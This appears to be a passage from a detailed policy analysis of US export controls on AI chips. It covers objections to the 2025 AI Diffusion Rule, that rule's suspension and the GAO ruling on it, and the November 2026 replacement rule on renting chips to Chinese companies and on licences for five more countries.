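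Objections to the rule's aim were more common abroad, because keeping frontier training in the United States and 18 allies would exclude all other countries. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", Notes from Poland (2025) reported. China's government said it firmly opposed the restrictions, according to China Daily (2025).

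The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cared less about American leadership than about the danger, which it has long warned of, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) connected export controls with a possible coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. BIS had not presented the rule as a step towards a pause. But a government that wanted one would need to know where the large clusters were, and VEUs would have had to report that.

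### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

The most common objection was that countries unable to buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. A bank or ministry that moves its work to a cloud provider needs to know that the provider can add capacity later, and Smith wrote that Microsoft's customers in Tier 2 countries had begun to doubt that Microsoft could. He expected them to look to China, and called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector. Like McCormick and Franklin, he compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, in which China had taken an early lead.

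In a second essay, *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) explained how China might compete with weaker chips. Buyers can make up for slower chips by installing more of them. Foreign orders would also give Chinese manufacturers the money to improve, so Beijing would not have to subsidize them directly. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, pointed out that Chinese cloud companies were already expanding abroad. Alibaba was offering more AI models and tools overseas, and Huawei had opened a data center in Egypt.

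The argument depended on whether China could make enough chips to export, and the companies making the argument offered little evidence that China could. The most detailed figures came from Anthropic, which supported the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) compared Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's GB200. The Huawei chip could perform 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the Nvidia chip 2,500 trillion. The 910C also did half as much work per watt. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 percent of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects.

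By BIS's formula, a 910C has a total processing performance of 780 × 16, or 12,480, about four fifths of an H100's. Replacing a country's whole allocation of 50,000 H100s would take about 63,000 910Cs. These would use more electricity than newer Nvidia chips, and their software was much less mature, but a Gulf state with cheap power might accept that. Supply was a bigger problem than speed. Swissinfo wrote in its report on the rule that Switzerland would have few options if it lost American supplies, because no other country came close to producing the latest generation of chips.

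Later figures also suggested that Huawei had few chips to export. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese buyers. If all were 910Cs, they would equal about 158,000 H100s, or about what the rule allocated to three of the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, which implies that Kessler's estimate was too low. But even 600,000 910Cs equal only about 470,000 H100s.

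Chinese companies wanted far more AI chips than Huawei could make. Anthropic reported that they had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced computing power for the Chinese market, before the Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP also pointed to trouble with Chinese chips, citing a Financial Times report that DeepSeek's attempt to use them had delayed its next model.

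Exports were tiny by comparison. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026, but the government soon withdrew the announcement. If they were 910Cs, the chips would have replaced less than 5 percent of Malaysia's allocation under the rule.

The comparison with 5G was misleading for the same reason. Huawei could offer foreign mobile operators good, cheap 5G equipment in large quantities, and no large American company made the main radio equipment. In AI chips, American companies had the better product, and Huawei could not meet demand in China. The warning about substitutes was therefore weak for 2025 to 2027, the years the caps covered, but more convincing for later years. A company that adapted its software to Huawei's chips might keep buying them, and the threat of American caps gave it a reason to start adapting it early.

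Buyers could adopt Chinese models much sooner than Chinese chips. A company in Jakarta, for example, could run a Chinese open model on the Nvidia chips it already had, without any new hardware from Huawei. CSIS warned that the rule would push Tier 2 countries towards open-weight models, because publishing a model's weights removed them from American control. It expected China to benefit most, since DeepSeek and others were already presenting the country as the main supporter of open AI.

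### Allies in the second tier

Within hours of the announcement, the European Commission objected in its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". It said that letting the EU buy advanced chips without limits was also in America's interest. In the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers worried about "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint and debated it on 11 February, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

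The rule posed little short-term risk to these governments. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, said his country was using less than 10 percent of its new limit, which would be fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. He expected no effect on Polish AI in 2025 or 2026, but saw a long-term problem. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish research institute PISM, also concluded that the limits could eventually hurt Poland's ability to develop advanced models.

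The rule immediately offended officials in Poland and Switzerland. Poland's digital minister had promised to make the country a European leader in AI factories only days before the rule came out. Standerski called the American decision "incomprehensible" and warned that it could harm economic relations, Polskie Radio reported. Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, also found the decision difficult to understand and argued that the United States benefited from the advanced research that Swiss institutes did with American chips, according to Swissinfo.

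BIS said that a Tier 1 country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and that the country's companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served US and allied interests. The second criterion is so broad that nobody outside the government could have used it to predict the list. Glueck noted that the leaked draft had named 20 countries and that Switzerland and Poland had disappeared from the list about two weeks later. He also mocked the system for putting Israel in the same category as Yemen.

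The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed that BIS use its existing country groups, including one for countries that pose little export risk. It complained that more than 20 NATO members were in Tier 2. The correct number was 19 out of 32, still more than half of the alliance.

Supporters of the rule did little to defend its list of top-tier countries. Anthropic suggested letting countries with strong data-centre security and export controls move to a better tier, and the former Biden adviser Phillips-Robins also thought the list left out low-risk partners. The omissions were a serious mistake but easy to correct, because adding the rest of the EU, Switzerland and Israel would have met most of the complaint without changing how the caps or the VEU programme worked.

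European officials continued to object after the rule ended. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, Virkkunen again said that Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). The Commission asked that emergency measures to address the risks of advanced models not discriminate against partners.

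### Complexity and timing

John Neuffer, who led the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained in the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that a policy shift of this size was being "rushed out the door days before a presidential transition". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, objected that BIS had not formally asked for outside comments before acting. Its vice president, Jonathan McHale, asked the incoming administration to review both the rule and the process (CCIA, 2025). Several trade associations made the same case in a letter to Biden, published by the NFTC (2025), a trade group for companies that do business abroad.

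BIS did not have to consult anyone first, because Congress had exempted export controls from the usual procedure for making regulations. Officials also had reason to keep quiet, since buyers who expect a limit tend to stock up. But the comment period was much less useful because companies had to comply with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, the day comments were due. The Semiconductor Industry Association sent its comments a month early, hoping the new administration would make changes before then.

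The complaints about complexity were most convincing when they were specific. The rule let companies receive chips to develop, make or store them, but the association pointed out that BIS's definitions of these activities left out repair, so a company that sent chips abroad for repair might have needed a licence. An identical replacement for a failed chip could also have counted against the importing country's allocation, even though it added no computing power.

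Another of the association's examples was weaker. It described unfinished chips passing through factories in several countries and being counted repeatedly, so that 0.9 million TPP of computing power became 2.7 million in the countries' totals. But BIS counted only licensed shipments against an allocation, and the exemption for manufacturers would probably have covered many of the shipments in this example.

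Glueck found what may have been a more serious mistake in the security terms. BIS had based them on FedRAMP High, one part of which requires data centers to be on US territory or somewhere under US jurisdiction. Read literally, the terms would have disqualified every foreign data center from a programme BIS had created to approve them. BIS almost certainly did not intend this and could have fixed it with a sentence of guidance, but companies investing billions of dollars could not be sure that BIS would issue it.

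Critics and supporters agreed that BIS needed more people and money. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS could run the system while the Trump administration was cutting federal staff. Smith wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve companies faster and catch more smugglers, and Anthropic asked for more money for enforcement.

In Congress, the criticism of complexity came from both parties. Seven Republican senators called the policy a "rushed midnight rule" and asked Lutnick to replace it before the May deadline (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In July 2025, after the Commerce Department had dropped the rule, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Mike Rounds agreed with critics that it was too complicated. But they wanted any replacement to keep most of the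 computing power for frontier training in the United States, one of the rule's main aims (Warren and Rounds, 2025).

### Would the rule have favoured the largest cloud companies?

The Semiconductor Industry Association thought universal VEU status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. Those companies could have built data centers without using up the country allocations, while smaller American providers that could not meet the security terms would have had to share them. The association also expected companies to apply early and request more chips than they needed, sometimes just to keep them from a competitor. The rule's purchase-order requirement would have made this harder.

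The percentage limits gave large companies another advantage. A universal VEU that owned two million H100-equivalents could put 140,000 of them in Malaysia under the 7 percent limit, while one that owned 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. Glueck pointed out that installing chips in Texas for video games or office software would let a company install more in Malaysia for any purpose, including purposes that worried BIS. He argued that the danger of a given number of chips in a foreign country did not depend on what the company did at home.

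BIS was trying to keep most of each company's computing power in the United States and its allies, and a percentage limit does this better than a fixed number. But a percentage limit doesn't stop a very large company from building a large cluster in a Tier 2 country, which one would expect a security rule to prevent.

Glueck also argued that a company with universal VEU status could serve only about three and a half Tier 2 countries, because 25 percent divided by 7 percent is 3.57. He concluded that most countries would get no American chips from these companies. But 3.57 is the minimum number of countries a company would need to use its full 25 percent. It could have put 1 percent of its chips in each of 25 countries.

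Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears" in the title of their January 2025 analysis, suggesting that Microsoft would gain from the rule and Oracle would lose. Regulatory capture means that a company gets a regulator to serve its interests. The little public evidence on Microsoft's lobbying suggests this did not happen, since Fortune, citing the New York Times, reported that Microsoft had joined Nvidia and Oracle in lobbying against the rule before its release. Still, Microsoft's February 2025 proposal would have served it well. Without the caps, Microsoft could have built as much as it liked in Tier 2, while its smaller competitors would still have had to pay for guards, audits and staff vetting.

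National VEU status allowed for a strong local competitor in a Tier 2 country if the two governments reached the necessary agreement in time. The Commerce Department dropped the rule before anyone could see its effect on competition.

The critics were right that the rule would have concentrated the market. They gave less attention to how a small agency could have supervised a more open market.

### Smuggling and the fear of losing data centers

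Anthropic made the fullest public case for the rule, and it had commercial reasons to do so. It bought computing power rather than selling chips, it competed with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and its models ran on scarce chips that foreign data center operators also wanted.

On smuggling, it argued that controls on individual countries had failed because Chinese companies kept opening shell companies in places where BIS did not require a licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had made the same argument on 2 January 2025. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged BIS to go ahead with the rule and called for "a global answer to the PRC's global circumvention efforts". They accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the draft's complexity.

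Anthropic's evidence varied in quality. It cited a Korean case in which smugglers had sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. Those chips were worth about $226 each, while an H100 cost about $25,000, so they were probably not the kind used to train frontier models. A second case was much more relevant. Singaporean prosecutors were pursuing a fraud case over $390 million of servers, which Anthropic described as a scheme to send Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. At $25,000 each, $390 million would buy at most about 15,600 H100s, or nine times the small-order limit. A single buyer in Singapore could have ordered that many without a licence under the old rules, but not under the new one.

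Because smugglers could still have split their purchases into small orders, Anthropic asked BIS to lower the small-order limit, though it did not propose a number. Chipmakers wanted the limit raised. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the TPP of some members' products had almost quadrupled in two years and expected the fixed limit to become too small for ordinary data centers. Both could be right, because an order that looks ordinary to a seller may still be large enough to interest a smuggler.

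Glueck replied that cloud companies were not the problem. They owned and operated their chips, so they knew where each one was, and customers who rented a chip could not physically take it. This was a good argument against treating Oracle's data centers as a smuggling risk, but it did not address the concern about remote access. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cited a press report that Chinese organizations were using restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Semiconductor Industry Association also raised the problem of remote access and noted that chipmakers could not prevent it.

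Anthropic warned strongly against any pause while officials rewrote the rule, because it expected Chinese companies to use the time to stockpile AI chips. Friendly buyers were already stockpiling, including Israel's defence establishment, which was speeding up its purchases before the limits took effect, according to Ynetnews' *Left out of the future*.

Anthropic also worried that companies would build their data centers abroad. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Chinese companies had come to dominate solar panels and batteries, which Americans had invented. Anthropic wrote that the United States could become similarly dependent on foreign computing power within three to five years. Warren and Rounds cited the same history in their letter.

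In early 2025 this was still only a forecast. The big American cloud companies had well over half of their computing power in the United States, and Microsoft planned to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI data center budget there. Smith even argued that foreign sales helped pay for American construction and kept factories busy, including one in Indiana that made generators for data centers in Poland.

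Anthropic also argued that chips and power equipment were too scarce to build on a large scale both in the United States and abroad. If so, a chip that BIS kept out of Malaysia would probably have gone to a data center in Texas, and Nvidia would have lost little money on it. This weakens the industry's claim that the caps would have cut the revenue that pays for new chips, at least until supply caught up with demand. It also means the caps would have helped American AI developers at the expense of foreign ones, even where nobody suspected the foreign buyer of wrongdoing.

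### Bargaining power

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi saw the demand for American chips as a "once-in-a-generation moment" to pull countries away from China. They wanted BIS to deny advanced American chips to any country with a Chinese military base, and to deny the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country that hosted Huawei's cloud services. They still had serious doubts about Microsoft's deal with G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Chinese partners, but agreed that such deals could work.

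Anthropic proposed more detailed terms. It wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

A few governments reacted to the rule as its designers had hoped. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* reported that Israel's economy ministry said it was working on legislation to meet American standards. Others turned to diplomacy and lobbying. Poland's embassy asked Washington for an explanation, and Switzerland hired Akin Gump, one of the biggest lobbying firms in Washington, to help with chip access, according to Swissinfo. BIS was partly to blame for this, because it hadn't published steps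 for joining Tier 1, which left governments little to do except lobby.

Washington got security terms from the EU in August 2025, three months after dropping the rule. Bermingham (2025) reported in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* that a trade deal committed the bloc to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security standards against leaks to "destinations of concern". The United States used the threat of tariffs to get the deal, so the deal shows that it could get such promises without putting 17 EU countries in a lower tier, but not that chip caps would have worked. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought that fear of export controls had also played some part in Europe's commitments.

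The value of this bargaining power also depended on what the president chose to ask for. In May 2025 Senate Democrats accused Trump of recklessly undermining the chip controls as he negotiated with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries had worked with Huawei and held exercises with the Chinese military, and the senators wanted any deal to include safeguards against passing the technology on to China or Russia. They had a partisan reason to attack the president, but the risk was real. An administration could trade chips for investment or diplomatic favours as well as for security terms, and the AI Diffusion Rule would not have prevented this, because it left the terms of each agreement to the administration.

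## How was the rule withdrawn, and which controls replaced it?

The Trump administration suspended the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release in May 2025 and took another 18 months to remove it from the regulations. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 has no country caps and no control on model weights. It mainly restricts Chinese companies, including those that rent chips abroad, and adds licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

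### The announcement of May 2025

BIS announced its plan to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The PDF version of the announcement is dated 12 May. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told his staff not to enforce the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Commerce Department promised to formally repeal the rule and, at some later point, replace it.

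The press release, as quoted by Kharon (2025), a firm that researches sanctions and trade risk, gave two main reasons for withdrawing the rule: it "would have stifled American innovation", and it had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia, Oracle and European governments had been making both complaints since January. The announcement came as Trump began a visit to the Gulf, where he was negotiating large sales of the chips the rule covered.

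BIS issued three documents with the announcement. The first concerned Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, which BIS reasoned the company had probably designed or made using American technology without the necessary licence. Under US export law, someone who knowingly uses an item obtained through a violation can be guilty of another violation, even in a third country. BIS first wrote that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US law, but soon softened this to a warning that using them risked breaking it. The document partly addressed the fear that buyers would turn to Huawei, since they might hesitate to buy chips that could get them into trouble with the US government.

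The second document was the policy statement on training models for companies from embargoed countries, in which BIS threatened to put offenders on the Entity List. Reed Smith notes that the statement relied on "catch-all" controls, which can apply to almost any product if the seller knows that the buyer will use it for a prohibited purpose. The third document listed warning signs of smuggling, such as a buyer that could not show its data center had enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

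Kharon saw the documents as aimed more narrowly at China. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) similarly describes a move from broad licensing towards "tailored, risk-based controls". But the documents explained existing law and created no new licence requirement. A Malaysian or Brazilian company with no Chinese owner could order as many chips as it could pay for, as it could before 2025.

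Suspending the rule returned buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to the 2023 controls, which required a licence even for small orders. They then depended on licences that the US government negotiated country by country.

### A suspended rule that was still law

Law firms described the announcement differently. Reed Smith wrote that BIS planned to rescind the rule, while Cassidy Levy Kent wrote that it had done so. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025), from Wiley Rein, said that BIS had announced the rescission. BIS was partly responsible for the confusion, because it said on its website that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

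An agency normally has to publish a new regulation to repeal an old one. Until BIS did so, the worldwide licence requirement, the caps and the control on model weights stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US rules in force. A company that ignored them was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce them, which BIS could easily withdraw.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the department should have sent its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days in which to use special procedures to reject the rule. The act's definition of a rule covers most statements in which an agency sets policy for the future, so it can include a press release.

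The Commerce Department argued that it had not yet taken final action because the press release only began a process. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, in which the court held that an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review an agency's action. It also found that the order not to enforce was complete in itself. The department had not asked for comments on the order or named any later step for reconsidering it.

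The department also argued that it had only decided how to use its own enforcement staff. It compared the announcement to a Justice Department memorandum that told prosecutors to pursue everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO had not treated that memorandum as a rule that must go to Congress, but it saw an important difference between the two cases. The memorandum had changed how prosecutors used their time without changing the immigration laws or migrants' rights and duties, while the Commerce Department had in effect cancelled every duty and exception in the AI Diffusion Rule for everyone.

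GAO drew a similar contrast with student loans. In 2023 the Department of Education gave borrowers a year in which it would not punish missed payments, but they still owed the money and interest kept building up. In practice, companies covered by the AI Diffusion Rule had no remaining obligation. The Commerce Department also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal decision about staff.

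On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that the department had to submit it to Congress. It did not reach the same conclusion about the planned repeal, because the department had taken no formal steps towards it and there was nothing final for Congress to review.

The decision had little practical force. GAO could not order BIS to begin enforcing the caps, and Congress could have rejected the policy only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. It mattered more for procedure, because an agency that could suspend a regulation indefinitely by press release, without going to Congress, would have little reason to repeal one formally.

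### Did Chinese companies abroad still need a licence?

The suspension also cast doubt on a control that almost nobody in Washington wanted to drop, the November 2023 licence requirement for the foreign branches of companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS had put this requirement in section 744.23 of the export regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule would require a licence for every buyer of the most powerful chips, anywhere in the world, so BIS moved the earlier requirement for those chips into the new worldwide one, in section 742.6.

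BIS then stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It had already moved the licence requirement for chips in the top category, 3A090.a, into a paragraph that it now promised not to enforce, but it had not moved the requirement for weaker chips. A seller reading the regulations literally in late 2025 could therefore have concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence for weaker chips but not for the best ones.

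On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the suspension, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied in every country outside the United States. Its promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement excluded buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. On 17 June, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products that contained the chips.

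Law firms disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) treats the requirement as fully in force throughout. Crowell & Moring write that the guidance resolved an ambiguity created by the rule's withdrawal. Holland & Knight (2026) trace the problem to the move between sections and note BIS's explanation that it had "received questions" about the older requirement.

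Greenberg Traurig has the better reading of the law. The text of section 742.6 never changed, and BIS had said in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but this requirement predated the rule. Still, Crowell & Moring's description fits what companies could reasonably have understood at the time. Kessler had given an instruction not to enforce the rule, and BIS did not publicly distinguish the old requirement from the new ones for over a year.

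BIS also told legitimate data-center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips. This suggests that BIS thought some companies had misunderstood the requirement. It did not say how many chips Chinese-owned companies had obtained in the meantime.

### Easier sales to China in January 2026

While the status of Chinese subsidiaries was still unclear, BIS made it easier for companies in China itself to buy American chips. Its rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (about 15,800) but faster memory, falls within both limits. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

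The official text in the Federal Register required the exporter to show that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them. The exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50 percent of what it shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to check its own customers to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and each shipment had to be tested in the United States before export.

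Under the 50 percent limit, if Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to sell up to 200,000 in China. That is four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to India for three years. BIS could refuse any application, so actual sales could be lower. But the Biden administration had planned to limit chip sales to friendly countries partly to keep chips from reaching China. The new policy allowed direct sales to China and left most friendly countries without a limit.

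BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese cloud company could therefore hope for approval to install H200s in Shanghai but not in Singapore, where American officials could have inspected them more easily.

The January rule left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations. The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March without publishing it, and the next version came eight months later.

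### A licence for renting chips to Chinese companies

BIS released the replacement in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on publication on 19 November. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it was an interim final rule. In its press release, BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which was unusual because BIS normally writes export controls itself. The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, as an executive order had told agencies to do.

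Its most important new control covers remote access, which earlier controls largely left out. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS kept its position that the rental itself is not an export, but attached a condition to the chips. Under the new section 744.24, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based in an embargoed country or Macau, or has its ultimate parent there. In export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. BIS also expects sellers and data centers to find out who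 owns their customers.

The condition still applies after the chips arrive. A Malaysian company that bought 5,000 H100s to serve local banks would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer's subsidiary two years later. The chips would not move, but the change in their use would count as a transfer within Malaysia. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to an owner that took no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because BIS removed the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

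"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100-equivalents

At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They could complete a run the size of DeepSeek V3's, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in about four months. The threshold therefore leaves room for research and for training modest models, but not frontier models.

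For Chinese companies, this is much stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule, under which a company could have rented 20,000 H100s for four months and stayed below 10^26 operations. The November rule covers both training and inference and does not require BIS to work out how many operations a customer has performed.

The rule is less strict about applications, which BIS will review case by case. A Chinese developer may therefore have a better chance of renting 5,000 chips in Malaysia than of buying them there.

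BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS judged that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares large Chinese internet companies much trouble, but it will be hard to police. A customer can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the data center's operator may not be able to tell the difference without looking closely at the customer's work.

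Counting the chips may also cause problems. BIS adds together the chips in data centers that are networked to share work and operate as one, so an owner cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers. It could use them to answer customers' questions or run many small experiments, but not for a large training run, which needs its chips to work as one machine. The main descriptions also leave it unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data center's Chinese customers together. Ten customers with 100 chips each would need a licence only if they are counted together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be among the main subjects of comments to BIS.

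The control appears not to cover data centers in the United States. BIS describes it as applying to overseas data centers, and an American company that buys chips and installs them in Texas has not exported anything. The AI Diffusion Rule did address the rental of such chips to foreign customers, though weakly, through its conditions on approved companies and its warning to cloud providers.

Data centers already renting more than 758 H100-equivalents to Chinese companies had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they would "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements on the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The data centers have a strong argument, since BIS had held for 17 years that renting out computing power was not an export. Their position is weaker if they bought the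 chips knowing that a particular Chinese company would control them, because the November 2023 requirement might already have applied.

### Five more countries

BIS also required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in addition to the countries covered since 2023. It said these five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to someone who could not have bought them legally. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

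Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, as long as the seller reports the shipment. This gives American cloud companies a large advantage. Oracle, for example, can install as many chips in Malaysia as it likes, without the old 7 percent limit or security terms, if it does not rent too many of them to Chinese companies.

Small American companies gain as well, because the new exclusion depends on nationality and not, like the old percentage limits, on size.

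Malaysian companies do worse under the November rule, which removed the small-order exception. A Malaysian university that wants a few dozen H100s apparently needs a licence. Companies from close allies also need one. A Japanese cloud company could have applied for universal VEU status and built in Malaysia on the same terms as Microsoft, but the new exclusion covers only American companies.

BIS has better evidence for this list than it had for the roughly 150 countries in Tier 2. Singaporean prosecutors were already pursuing a case over $390 million of servers, and Malaysia had become one of the main places where Chinese companies rented chips. But controls on a few countries may only move the smuggling elsewhere, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned. BIS evidently expects this, as it said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions,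 new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system. Governments outside the five therefore have some reason to act against smugglers before Washington adds their countries to the list.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, which meant country allocations were no longer needed. It also removed 4E091, the control on the weights of closed models. King & Spalding, a law firm, had listed three new licence exceptions in the original rule, and only the one for companies that develop, make or store chips survives.

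That surviving exception is useful now because Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have many factories that package chips or build them into servers. Without it, the new licence requirement could have interrupted production of servers that American companies want to buy.

BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The agency can therefore add a country to the list, or control a chip in a data center in an unlisted country, without first extending US jurisdiction there.

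The November rule also covers companies that design their own AI chips and pay a factory such as TSMC to make them. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is meant for AI data centers unless they can show otherwise or the designer has BIS's approval. The November rule gives designers in countries that need licences for AI chips fewer ways to overcome this presumption. This will make it harder for a front company in one of the five countries to order chips for a Chinese developer that could not order them itself.

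The main differences between the old rule and the new one are as follows.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Large clusters and frontier training outside the listed allies, and smuggling to China | Chinese and other embargoed-country companies that rent chips abroad, and smuggling through third countries |
| Countries that need a licence | All, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders | Broadly those covered since 2023, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
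| Quantity limits | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per Tier 2 country, with separate limits for VEUs | No country allocations; a licence for renting more than about 760 H100-equivalents to embargoed-country companies |
| Model weights | Licence for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if stronger than the best open model | No general control |
| Training location | VEUs needed permission to train controlled models outside Tier 1 | No restriction on location as such |
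| American cloud company in Malaysia | At most 7 percent of its AI computing power there, as a universal VEU | No licence if the seller reports the shipment |

The largest change of purpose is in the row on training location. Under the November rule, an American company can train its most advanced model in Malaysia or Brazil and leave the weights there. A Malaysian company can do the same if it gets a licence for enough chips, because no general rule limits the size of the model it trains. BIS still says it wants to prevent the training of advanced models, but only by companies from embargoed countries.

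The department can still restrict models by letter after the repeal of 4E091. It had used a letter, rather than that category, to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Reactions, and bills in Congress

John Moolenaar, who had supported the AI Diffusion Rule, also welcomed its replacement. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step and said that the most advanced American AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This is true of the newest chips, but BIS had made sales of the H200 to China possible in January.

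The new remote-access control matters because it can apply to a data center in any foreign country, as long as enough of the center's computing power goes to a company from an embargoed one. BIS had restricted sales to embargoed countries years earlier. Some news reports made the new control sound narrower than it is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), published in CyberScoop, rightly emphasized the extra scrutiny of data centers abroad, but a summary published with the article placed those data centers in embargoed countries.

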